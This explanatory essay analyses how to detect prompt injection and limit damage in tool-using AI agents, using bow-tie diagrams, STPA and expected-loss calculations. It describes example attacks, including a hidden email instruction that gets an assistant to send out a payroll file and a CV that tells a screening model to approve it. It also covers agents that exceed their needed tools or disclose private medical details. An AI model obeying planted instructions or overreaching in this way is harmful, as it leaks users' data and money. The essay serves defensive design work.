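# Detecting hostile input and limiting damage in tool-using AI agents

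## Tool-using agents, hostile input and the bow-tie diagram

A tool-using agent is a language model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools such as email, a web browser, a database or a command line. Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, and some of it may be hostile input, meaning content written to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. Security researchers have called this kind of attack prompt injection since 2022. Some defences try to recognise the attack in the text or in the agent's resulting action. Others limit what a misled agent can do, whether or not anyone notices the attack. Safety engineers in the oil and chemical industries have spent decades on the related problem of combining safeguards that each sometimes fail, and they often lay the safeguards out on a chart called a bow-tie diagram.

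### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, explains how other software acts on that text. A developer gives the model a list of tools and the input format each one requires. When the model's output contains a tool request, the application around the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The application then sends the whole conversation back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation.

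Suppose an office worker has an email assistant with three tools: search the mailbox, read a message, and send a message. She asks it to find this week's emails about an office move and send a summary to her colleague Priya. The model requests a search, the application runs it, and the search returns four messages. The model then requests the text of each. Three are ordinary, but the fourth comes from outside the company. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white background below the signature, for any assistant to forward the latest payroll file to an unfamiliar address. The application adds this message to the conversation like the others. The model should now write the summary, but it instead requests a search for the payroll file and then requests that the file be sent to that address. The application runs both requests because they are correctly formed and the assistant is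 allowed to search this mailbox and send from it.

The hostile sentence sat in the mailbox, entered the conversation and shaped a request, but it did no harm until the application carried out that request. Developers can put a check just before that step. Anthropic's guide to its agent toolkit describes hooks that intercept, change or block a tool call before it runs. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, conclude that injection into an agent with tools is more a problem of authorisation than of content. Here, whether an email should have been able to trigger a transfer of payroll data matters more than what the email said.

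### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct if the hostile instruction arrives in the user's own message, and indirect if it arrives in content the agent reads while working. The payroll attack is indirect. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives another indirect example. A recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. Without needing access to that system, a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

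Narisetty and colleagues regard indirect injection as the harder case for agents. In their threat model, web pages, retrieved documents, tool results, files, emails and the agent's stored memory are all untrusted. They treat the user's own message as trusted, but note that someone can trick a user into pasting hostile text. They also assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack in response, but cannot alter the model or the code that enforces permissions. This assumption is demanding but sensible for any product that an attacker can buy and experiment on.

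### One stream of text

Developers tell the model which text to obey by labelling the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools. They also train the model to treat tool results as information, not as instructions. But as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains, the application joins all these sources into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the same layers of the network process every token. Because the labels are more text in that sequence, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

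Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how labels affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the activations. Because the text was the same under every label, the probe could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85 percent as "reasoning" when the labels were correct, 83 percent when every label was removed, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was labelled as user text. This test used one conversation and one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but in a test of three models, text that sounded like a user still scored between 79 and 88 percent as user text when placed under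 a tool label. In these tests, the style of a passage, which an attacker controls, affected the probe's scores more than the label, which is all the developer controls. In separate tests on agents, injections succeeded more often the more strongly the probe mistook their source.

How far can better training repair this? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical limit. Imagine an ideal guesser who sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate such a guesser can reach is

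P = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 when they do not overlap at all, which makes the error zero, and 0 when they are identical, which reduces the guesser to tossing a coin. Words like "you" and "should" appear in instructions and in data alike, and the model gives each word the same starting vector wherever it appears. Some overlap at the input is therefore certain.

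The result is weaker than it may sound. Pant and colleagues assume rather than derive the overlap deeper in the network, where context has changed the vectors. Their formula also allows very good separation, since a distance of 0.98 leaves an error of only 1 percent. Their main theorem concerns the fairly narrow property that re-encoding an untrusted text without changing its meaning should never change what the model authorises. A model that carried out every planted instruction, regardless of its encoding, would have that property and still be useless as a guard. The theorem is therefore a reason to distrust guarantees about the model, but it gives no estimate of how often attacks work and does not cover designs in which something outside the model decides which tool calls may run.

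Even if a model could perfectly identify the source of each sentence, a difficulty would remain, because users sometimes want an agent to act on what it reads. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent summarising an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The page mentions that the issue depends on another one, so the agent sensibly summarises both. Tool documentation is also outside text, and it is useful only because it changes what an agent does. These cases differ from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it moves the task, but neither has a crisp definition yet. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* introduced a formal measure of separation because no established one existed, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists separating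 instructions from data as an open research problem, adding "if attainable".

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL injection, which David C dates back nearly thirty years, is an earlier example of this confusion. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a web shop builds its queries by pasting the customer's surname between two quotation marks. If a visitor types a quotation mark and then a command into the surname box, the database executes that command as part of the query.

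Parameterised queries, rather than better recognition of malicious surnames, solved SQL injection. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the surname, and the database determines the query's structure before inserting the surname. It then treats whatever the surname contains as a value, not a command, so nobody has to judge whether the surname looks suspicious.

Narisetty and colleagues group prompt injection with buffer overflows (where input spills into memory that controls the program) and cross-site scripting (where a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser). They conclude from the history of these attacks that "detection lost and structure won". David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. That defence works because a database engine treats commands and values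 differently by design, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf.

Narisetty and colleagues accept that natural language has no grammar that would let a parser tell commands from values, so they want fixed rules outside the model to determine which actions may run. David C wants such rules too. They differ on how reassuring the SQL precedent is, and David C's caution seems right. Although a fix was available, SQL injection peaked only around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because so few of the websites built on SQL were protected against it.

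### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram shows how a particular loss of control could happen and what could follow from it. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, an industry handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute (EI), defines the parts. The diagram starts from a hazard, which is something useful that can do harm. The top event, in the centre, is the moment when people lose control of the hazard. Lines on the left connect each threat that could cause the top event to the centre, and lines on the right connect the centre to each consequence. Preventive barriers on the left-hand lines stop a threat from causing the top event, and mitigative barriers on the right-hand lines stop or reduce a consequence after control is lost. A degradation factor is a condition that weakens a barrier.

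The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, in December 2005 fits the scheme well. The details come from *Buncefield*, the report by the Competent Authority, the British regulators who investigated it. The hazard was petrol in large tanks, and the threat was overfilling. On a Saturday evening a pipeline began to deliver petrol into Tank 912, which could hold six million litres. Two preventive barriers protected the tank. A gauge showed the rising level in the control room and set off alarms, and an independent switch near the top was supposed to close the valves automatically. At 3:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising and no alarm sounded. The switch failed as well. The top event came at 5:37, when petrol began to pour out of the vents in the roof. Over 250,000 litres escaped, and a cloud of vapour spread across the site and beyond, then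 exploded just after six o'clock. The blast injured more than 40 people and killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

Both preventive barriers had been in poor condition for months. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and staff often freed it without recording the fault. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was there to deter tampering, and left it off. The same contractor maintained the gauge, so the two barriers shared a weakness even though they appeared independent.

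On the right-hand side of the diagram, the barriers against spilt liquid were a concrete wall around the tank, called a bund, and a system of drains. Several bunds leaked at joints whose sealant could not withstand fire, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater. Each consequence needs a barrier on its own line. A sound bund would have prevented much of the pollution but done little about the explosion, since vapour had already drifted over the wall.

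The two sides of the diagram also do not show which barriers at Buncefield depended on detection. The gauge and the switch could work only if they detected that the petrol was too high, while the bund could hold petrol whether or not anyone or anything had detected the problem.

The method's exact origin is uncertain. Pilkington, in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, traces the earliest mention to 1979 course notes that the chemical company ICI used at the University of Queensland. Interest grew after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988. Shell then funded research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester and became the first major company to adopt the diagram.

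The bow-tie's two halves come from older techniques. A fault tree starts from the top event and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, joining them with AND and OR. An event tree starts from the same event and works forwards, splitting at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Joining the two trees at the top event gives roughly a bow-tie, but the bow-tie is simpler. As CCPS and EI explain, each threat is in effect an OR and each barrier an AND (something challenged the barrier, and the barrier failed), but the diagram doesn't show this logic. It also leaves out the branches that end safely.

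The diagram's simplicity also limits it. MOD's *Bow-Tie Diagram*, guidance from the British Ministry of Defence, warns that the method offers no way to judge whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient, and that it yields no numbers unless someone links it to a fault tree or an event tree. de Ruijter and Guldenmund (2016), in *The bowtie method*, found that some bow-ties calculate risk while others only communicate it, and asked practitioners to state which kind they were drawing. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommended the diagram to AI developers because it is simple and focuses on controls, but cautioned that techniques from other industries would not be enough by themselves. One reason for caution is that an adaptive attacker searches for weak points, unlike the petrol at Buncefield.

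### Measures and limits

For an agent, the top event is the moment it begins to act on a hostile instruction. Three rates describe how well safeguards work against attacks. A detector's miss rate is the share of bad inputs or actions that it lets through. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it blocks or flags. The attack success rate, measured for the whole system, is the share of attacks that reach the attacker's goal. It means little without the number of attempts the attacker had. Miss rate and attack success rate can differ widely because an injection can be present without succeeding, a distinction that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses. If a detector misses 10 planted instructions in 100, and the agent carries 3 of those 10 through to the attacker's goal, the miss rate is 10 percent and the attack success rate is 3 percent.

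Other terms describe what a misled agent can reach. Permission scoping means giving an agent only the tools, data and rights that its task needs. An assistant that could email only Priya could not have sent the payroll file to the stranger, even if it failed to recognise the attack. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts the files, programs and network an agent can reach. Egress control restricts what data may leave an environment and where it may go. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo an action's effects, with how much effort and within what time. The office worker can delete a draft, but she cannot retrieve a payroll file from a stranger's inbox. Together these largely determine the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has.

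A stricter detector usually blocks more legitimate mail, and tighter permissions get in the way of legitimate work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right permissions depend on the task, which the user describes in one sentence and may change in the next. Had the worker asked her assistant to reply to whoever wrote about the move, a rule that allowed mail only to Priya would have broken the task, and the assistant would have had to get the correct address from messages that an attacker can write. A team building such an assistant has limited time, and its users have limited patience, so the team has to decide where to put its effort given that detectors miss some attacks.

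## Which safeguards detect attacks and which limit damage

The bow-tie for an assistant that can only search, read and send mail is fairly short, so suppose the company has since also let the office worker's assistant pay supplier invoices, delete files from a shared drive and save notes for later tasks. The hazard is now an assistant that both reads outside text and has real powers, a combination that also makes it useful. In the payroll attack, the top event occurs when the model requests a search for the payroll file. At that point, the application has not run the search and nothing has leaked.

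### The email assistant's bow-tie

Four threats lead to the top event and four consequences follow from it. Each line has its own plausible barriers:

| Line | Barriers on the line |
|---|---|
| Threat: an outside email carries the instruction | The search tool returns only mail from colleagues and known suppliers; a scanner checks each message for planted instructions |
| Threat: an invoice carries it | The application passes on only the amount, date and account number; a scanner checks the document |
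| Threat: someone tricks the worker into pasting it | A scanner checks pasted text |
| Threat: a saved note carries it | The application saves no notes while outside text is in the conversation |
| Consequence: data leaks | Mail goes only to an approved list of addresses; a classifier checks each outgoing message |
| Consequence: money goes to the attacker | Payments go only to existing suppliers, under a daily cap; a manager approves large ones |
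| Consequence: files disappear | Deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days; the assistant can delete only files it created |
| Consequence: the attack passes to another agent | The worker reads each draft before it goes out; the receiving agent's scanner checks incoming mail |

A safeguard that blocks one route of attack may not block another. The approved list doesn't stop an attack from spreading to Priya's assistant, because Priya is on the list and her assistant reads her mail. The sender filter doesn't help when the worker pastes in the hostile text herself.

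Consequences can also become threats. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe attacks in *The Promptware Kill Chain* as a sequence of up to seven stages, including planting text in an agent's memory and spreading to other agents and applications. Among 36 studies and incidents, they counted at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages. A note that a misled assistant saves on Monday is a consequence in Monday's bow-tie diagram and a threat in Tuesday's. Because attacks can also spread between agents, Priya's assistant needs its own diagram, with the office worker's assistant among the threats.

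### Where to put the top event

One could reasonably centre the same diagram on a different moment, such as when hostile text enters the context (the conversation that the model processes) or when an unauthorised action takes effect. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, splits an agent's run into belief (what it takes in), intention (what it plans) and permission (what the system lets it do). The text entering the context, the agent beginning to act and the action taking effect fall roughly at the ends of those stages.

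The choice of top event determines whether a barrier belongs on the left, where barriers prevent the event, or on the right, where they limit its damage. If the top event is hostile text entering the context, training a model to ignore planted instructions belongs on the right, because the text is already in. If the top event is the agent beginning to act or a large payment going through, that training belongs on the left. A manager's approval of the payment belongs on the right if the top event is the agent beginning to act, and on the left if it is the payment going through. Advice to "put prevention first" is therefore of little use until someone specifies what the barriers are supposed to prevent.

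It seems too early to say an agent has lost control when hostile text enters its context. An assistant that reads outside mail all day will eventually take in hostile text, often without consequence. If entry counted as loss of control, almost every safeguard would be classed as limiting damage, leaving little in the other group beyond filters on what the agent reads.

Placing the top event at the moment an action takes effect has the opposite problem. When the payroll file reaches the stranger's inbox, the top event and the consequence happen together, so no barrier can act between them. This placement would suit a deleted file, which the worker can recover, but not a leak.

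Placing the top event where the agent begins to act avoids both problems. At that point, the attacker's instruction has started to determine what the agent does, so control is lost, but there is still time to stop the harm. However, this moment can't be measured directly, because a search for the payroll file would be ordinary on another day. The definition must cover both answers and tool requests, because the CV-screening model in David C's example does its damage by recommending a candidate.

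### Two divisions, four kinds of safeguard

As at Buncefield, the side of the diagram shows when a barrier takes effect, not whether it depends on detection. Koessler and Schuett sketch a bow-tie for an AI model that copies itself without permission, and access restrictions appear on both sides of it, first to stop the copying and then to contain the copies. Detection can likewise come early or late. Crossing the two divisions gives four kinds of safeguard:

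| | Before the agent acts on the instruction | After it begins to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Detecting** | Input scanners | Action classifiers, human approval |
| **Limiting** | Keeping untrusted content out | Permissions, egress control, spending caps, undo |

"Before" and "after" refer to when a barrier takes effect, not when someone installs it. A developer sets permissions long before any attack, but they take effect when a misled agent requests something they don't allow.

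Process engineers make a similar distinction. In the glossary of the CCPS handbook, a passive barrier such as a bund is always present and needs no action, while an active barrier has to detect a problem, decide what to do and act. These categories don't match limiting and detecting exactly. An approved list of recipients limits damage, but it looks like an active barrier because software checks every address. *More Effective Bow Ties and Better Siting and Layout of Facilities*, a 2017 conference paper on the CCPS and EI handbook, has a category that fits the list better. It calls a barrier "continuous" when its designers have settled the detecting and deciding in advance and only the acting remains, as with ventilation that runs all the time. Similarly, the software only compares each address with a list that a person drew up beforehand, and it works the same way whether or not the message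 is an attack.

The main reason to use both kinds of safeguard is that they fail in different ways. Safeguards that detect attacks fail when they misclassify the attacker's latest wording, while those that limit damage fail when someone guessed wrong beforehand about what the task would need.

Shi and colleagues found that defences cluster at the belief and intention stages and neglect authorisation. *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security* (Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues, 2019) found a similar imbalance among people drawing bow-tie diagrams. Students identified most of the threats and consequences that experts did, and some extra ones, but concentrated on preventive barriers, even though the right-hand side of the diagram has room for barriers that act after the event. Experienced professionals balanced the two kinds.

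No kind of safeguard looks sufficient by itself. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of eight defences, from text filters to monitors on the agent's actions. None combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay.

### Hard cases

For a borderline safeguard, it helps to ask whether it would still work if nobody and nothing recognised the attack.

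Training a model to refuse planted instructions is probably the hardest safeguard to classify, because it raises no alarm and has no separate checking step. It is a detecting barrier on the left, since it helps only if the model correctly treats a passage as untrusted. The probes of Ye and colleagues showed how much a passage's style can affect that judgment. Unusually, the detector and the agent are the same network. One common method, the instruction hierarchy, trains a model to give more weight to instructions from trusted sources. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this reduces the risk of injection without eliminating it, and notes that most evaluations tested models on their own rather than deployed agents.

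Human approval is partly a limit and partly a detector. If every payment over £1,000 waits for a manager, the wait is a limit, since it applies whether or not the payment looks odd. But approval belongs with the detectors, because the manager still has to spot the bad payment. If she approves everything, the wait only adds delay.

Keeping deleted files for 30 days so they can be restored limits damage without anyone having to judge which deletions are hostile, but somebody has to notice the loss within that period. This is usually easier than recognising an attack in advance, because whoever needs a missing file will notice it is gone. It fails for files that nobody opens in that time, such as tax records that aren't needed until spring.

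A rule that private data may not leave the company can be either a limit or a form of detection, depending on how the application identifies private data. If the application marks everything from the payroll folder as private, the rule is a limit. If a model reads each message and guesses whether the contents are private, the rule depends on detection, and a wrong guess can let private data out. The term "egress control" in a product description could refer to either.

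### The tests of a sound barrier

Bow-tie diagrams often include things that aren't barriers. CCPS and EI reproduce one from a drilling contractor with 20 supposed barriers on the left and 32 on the right, and warn that such numbers give managers a false sense of security. They require a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable, which typically leaves between one and five on each threat line. Training, audits and maintenance programmes don't qualify. They keep barriers in working order, but an audit can't stop a tank from overflowing. For an agent, a written security policy and a programme of test attacks belong in the same category.

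An effective barrier on the left of the bow-tie can stop the threat by itself, while one on the right may only reduce the consequence. Barriers on the same line are independent if no single fault would seriously weaken two of them at once, and if the threat doesn't disable the barrier meant to stop it. A barrier is auditable if someone can check that it works as intended. These tests are demanding, as three barriers from the email assistant's bow-tie show.

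**An input scanner built from a language model** can stop an attack by itself whenever it recognises one. It doesn't have to catch every attack to count as capable, since high-level switches on petrol tanks sometimes fail too. That claim is weaker against an adaptive attacker, who can keep rewriting the message until it passes. Independence is the larger problem. The scanner and the agent read the same hostile text, and if they share a model or similar training, wording that misleads one may well mislead the other. A team can audit the scanner by running known attacks through it every week. The scanner's ordinary log is less useful, because a month without alarms could mean that no attacks came or that it missed them all, much as the stuck gauge at Buncefield showed a steady level while the tank filled.

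**Human approval of outgoing mail** can be effective if the worker sees the real recipient and attachment and can refuse. The application should fill the approval screen from the actual tool request, so that the check doesn't depend on the agent. If the screen shows the agent's own description instead, a misled agent may describe the payroll file as a summary of the office move. The company can test this safeguard by slipping in requests that should be refused and counting how many the worker approves. That number tends to rise as people tire of being asked.

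An approved list of recipients prevents leaks by email to strangers by blocking messages to any address not on the list. It doesn't prevent leaks by other routes, such as a file-sharing tool. The check is independent of the model because ordinary code compares the address with the list, and the wording of an email can't change the result. That independence is lost if the list is the worker's address book and the assistant can add contacts to it. The safeguard is easy to audit by reading the list and trying to send a message to an address that isn't on it.

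The list performs best, but partly because its job is narrow. Limits also weaken as people add exceptions. Each time a legitimate message fails to send, someone has a reason to add another, and after a year the list may still look sound on the diagram but stop very little.

### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent can do harm even when nobody has attacked it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

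An input scanner would find nothing because no text in this story is hostile. A model that checks outgoing mail might catch the disclosure, but Doshi et al. point out that the developer would have to anticipate the problem, and that the model might not infer from the appointment's title that it is sensitive. An approved list of recipients wouldn't prevent the disclosure either, because the coworkers are legitimate recipients. A narrower limit would prevent it by withholding an event's details from the step that writes to a coworker who isn't attending.

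On the bow-tie, such mistakes form another threat line, on which the model misjudges the task. The top event has to widen slightly to include any case where the agent begins to do something its user didn't want, but the barriers on the right can stay as they are. A spending cap applies to a misread invoice just as it does to a fraudulent one. Action classifiers and human approval also still work, since they judge the action rather than the input, though they will still miss some unwanted actions. Safeguards that look for hostile text don't help, because these mistakes can happen without any.

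*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) treats agents as "benign but fallible". In its small experiment, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a task that required only reading and writing files, but it also had access to a command line and used it in 4 of 10 runs. Goel scores this as unsafe behaviour, which is a little harsh, since choosing a stronger tool than necessary isn't itself harm. We also can't infer much about today's rate from ten runs of a model that newer ones have since replaced. The experiment does show why removing the command line is attractive, since doing so prevents this kind of overreach without anyone having to decide whether an attacker, a misunderstanding or habit caused it.

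### Objections to the bow-tie

Koessler and Schuett criticise the bow-tie method for assuming a linear chain of causes and ignoring interactions between causes, consequences and controls. The assistant's saved notes already don't fit a linear chain well, because they lead from the right-hand side of the diagram back to the left. *ReSonAte* (2021), which uses bow-ties to estimate risk in autonomous vehicles while they operate, accepts the limitation but argues that linear models are sufficient for many common hazards. That seems a fair defence for a leak or a fraudulent payment, where one step follows another, but it is weaker for groups of agents that exchange messages.

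A simple bow-tie diagram can also hide dependence between barriers. *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers* notes that a common management or safety culture can link barriers that look independent, and that many bow-ties overestimate the number of real barriers on a line. Similarly, two scanners from different vendors may act as a single barrier if both use the same underlying model.

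Safeguards against random failures may not stop an attacker. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) examines the gates that release water from a dam. The usual safeguards, such as spare level sensors and alarms, are designed for random, uncoordinated failures. An attacker inside the control network could send the controller a falsely low water level and suppress the alarms at the same time. The controller would keep the gates shut, the operators would see nothing wrong, and the water would rise. Spare sensors wouldn't help if they all reported over the same stretch of network. An attacker could also wait for heavy inflow, whereas a random fault would coincide with it only by chance.

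Security researchers have tried to adapt the diagram. *Visualizing Cyber Security Risks with Bow-Tie Diagrams* (Bernsmed, Frøystad and colleagues, 2018) shows accidents and attacks on a single chart for ships' communications. It adds indicators for whether capable attackers exist, whether they have a window of opportunity and which vulnerabilities they could use. Another version, described in *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), attaches attack trees to the left-hand side. These trees show the alternative ways an attacker could reach a goal, so the analyst can rate each combination of failures once as an accident and once as an attack.

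These additions are more useful for diagramming an adversary than for calculating the adversary's chance of success. Bernsmed and colleagues assume that threats are independent, so three threats with a 10 percent chance each give a 27 percent chance that at least one occurs. An attacker who turns to invoices after email fails breaks this assumption, because the second threat then depends on the outcome of the first.

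The objection is therefore right about probabilities, and calculations of how barriers combine must account for it. It matters less when the bow-tie is used as a map, because a reviewer can still check whether one message could defeat any two barriers on a line. The reviewer will often find it better to pair a detector with a limit than to add a second detector, because hostile wording that gets past a scanner has no effect on a spending cap. An adversary will still look for the line with the fewest barriers, so a strong limit on payments helps little if the agent can send files out freely.

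The remaining objection is that bow-ties miss harms from combinations of tools. Reading a private file and posting to a public page may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other is a leak. In a subtler case from Goel, a coding agent runs in a sandbox but can trigger an automated pipeline that tests and releases software. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox with the company's production credentials, so the agent can use it to do what the sandbox forbids. An analyst who already knows about this combination can add it to a bow-tie as a separate line. But the diagram provides no procedure for finding it, and I can't see an easy fix within the method.

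### Deriving constraints with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from aviation and other high-risk fields, assumes that losses can come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. As Koessler and Schuett explain, the analyst lists the losses to avoid, models who or what controls each process, and looks for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because it doesn't happen, is wrong in the context, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long, or stops too soon. STPA therefore gives omissions as much attention as bad actions, including omissions that a bow-tie analysis starting from hostile messages would probably miss, such as an agent moving a meeting without telling anyone.

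Doshi et al. adapt the method to their calendar agent. They first identify the people it affects, including colleagues who never use it, and what each of them values. They count a violation of any of these values as a loss. The user values privacy, so disclosing private information is a loss, and colleagues value timely notice, so a late update is also a loss. They then ask what behaviour could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it. Notifications must leave out private information, and every change to an event must lead to a prompt notification.

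Software can't enforce requirements as loose as these, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into two precise rules. One concerns data flows. Event details are private to the people attending, anything derived from private data stays private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The other concerns the order of tool calls: after each change to an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee. A component outside the agent would intercept each tool call and apply one of four kinds of policy:

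- A blocklist forbids a flow, such as private data going into an email.
- A mustlist requires one, such as a notification after each change.
- An allowlist lets a safe flow proceed without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
- Confirmation sends unclear or high-stakes cases to the user, such as whether to include a private detail.

The first three safeguards limit damage, while confirmation relies on a person's judgement. Asking for confirmation only when an action could cause an actual loss should give the user fewer requests to read.

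To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the system in Alloy, a language whose analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and allow useful work, but weaker evidence about a deployed agent, because the researchers checked only a model and had not yet built the component that would enforce the rules.

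The guarantee also depends on labels, because a rule can't stop a private event title unless something has marked it as private. Doshi and colleagues want each tool to declare what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. A company can probably rely on such declarations from its own tools, but an unknown vendor's tool could carry a false label.

Koessler and Schuett call STPA complex and time-consuming, note that it has no standard procedure, and report disagreement over whether it finds more causes than older methods or just different ones. Developers don't have to use one method for everything. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, adapt both STPA and the bow-tie to AI. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine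 firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They doubt that today's opaque models can support many firm guarantees. A rule on tool calls partly avoids this difficulty because it constrains what the application runs, which doesn't require knowing what happens inside the model.

Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow-tie and using STPA for the complicated parts. For the email assistant, that would mean drawing the eight lines first, then using STPA wherever one tool's output can become another's input. Reading mail and paying invoices would be a sensible first pair. The bow-tie includes a cap on payments, but STPA might add a rule that an account number from an outside email cannot reach the payment tool until someone confirms it with the supplier by phone.

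## How to calculate where the next unit of effort should go

To decide whether to spend its next $100,000 on a better scanner or tighter permissions, a company needs an estimate of what each would save, which a bow-tie diagram doesn't provide. Real figures are scarce, so the worked examples below use invented ones chosen for easy arithmetic, and the comparisons matter more than the amounts.

### Expected loss

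If attacks are the only source of harm, the expected loss in a year is

expected loss = attacks × miss rate × damage per success

The miss rate here is for all the detecting barriers combined, including the model's own training to ignore planted instructions. Suppose a company's assistants face 1,000 attacks a year, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs $50,000. The company would lose $1 million a year from 20 successful attacks. Halving the miss rate would leave ten losses of $50,000, and halving the damage per success would leave twenty losses of $25,000. Either change saves $500,000, so the two are equally valuable under this formula.

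Agents' own mistakes break the tie. Suppose the assistants also make five harmful errors a year, such as telling colleagues about a private medical appointment, and each costs $50,000 as well. The formula becomes

expected loss = (attacks × miss rate + errors) × damage per incident

and the total rises to $1.25 million. Halving the damage now saves $625,000. Halving the miss rate still saves only $500,000, because it leaves the errors untouched. If the company faced 250 attacks a year and made 20 errors, the total would be the same, but halving the miss rate would save just $125,000.

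This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of limits. A classifier that judges actions would also catch some of the errors, and a single limit rarely halves all damage because it usually applies to only one kind. If fraudulent payments make up 40 percent of the $1.25 million, a cap that halves them saves $250,000 but does not reduce the damage from leaks and deletions. A scanner on incoming mail, by contrast, protects against every kind of damage a hostile email can cause.

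### The marginal rule

Halving the miss rate and halving the damage seldom cost the same. The company should spend each dollar where it reduces the expected loss most, and stop when no remaining option saves more than it costs. The cost has to include legitimate work that a safeguard slows or prevents.

Suppose a better scanner costs $100,000 a year and halves the miss rate. A further upgrade would halve it again but cost $200,000, because the remaining attacks are harder to recognise. Tighter permissions would halve the damage from every incident for $250,000 a year, most of it in lost work. Starting from the loss of $1.25 million, the choices look like this:

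| Expected loss | Next scanner upgrade | Tighter permissions | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,250,000 | Saves $500,000 for $100,000 | Save $625,000 for $250,000 | Scanner |
| $750,000 | Saves $250,000 for $200,000 | Save $375,000 for $250,000 | Permissions |
| $375,000 | Saves $125,000 for $200,000 | Already in place | Stop |

At the start, tightening permissions saves more in total, but upgrading the scanner saves more per dollar, so the scanner comes first. The second scanner upgrade is worth buying only if the company hasn't yet tightened permissions. Because the miss rate and the damage multiply, reducing one makes reducing the other less valuable. A company that budgets separately for detection and access control could easily overspend, since each team would count some of the same prevented losses.

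### Repeated attempts

An attacker who wants one payroll file can send a hundred differently worded emails and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k

because (1 − q)^k is the chance that all of them fail. With a miss rate of 1 percent, 100 attempts give the attacker about a 63 percent chance. Halving the miss rate helps less as the attempts mount up:

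| Attempts | Chance of success at a 1% miss rate | Chance at a 0.5% miss rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% | 38% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% | 8% |

Halving the damage from a leak, for example by letting the assistant read only half the payroll records, halves the expected loss in every row. This has an advantage over halving the miss rate only when the loss can happen just once. If every success does new damage, as with a series of fraudulent payments, the expected number of successes is k × q, so halving the miss rate also halves the expected loss, regardless of the number of attempts.

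Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. If a detector's only blind spot is a trick the attacker doesn't know, 100 attempts are hardly better than one. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. A company therefore needs to measure how the success rate changes with repeated attempts before it relies on a single-attempt figure.

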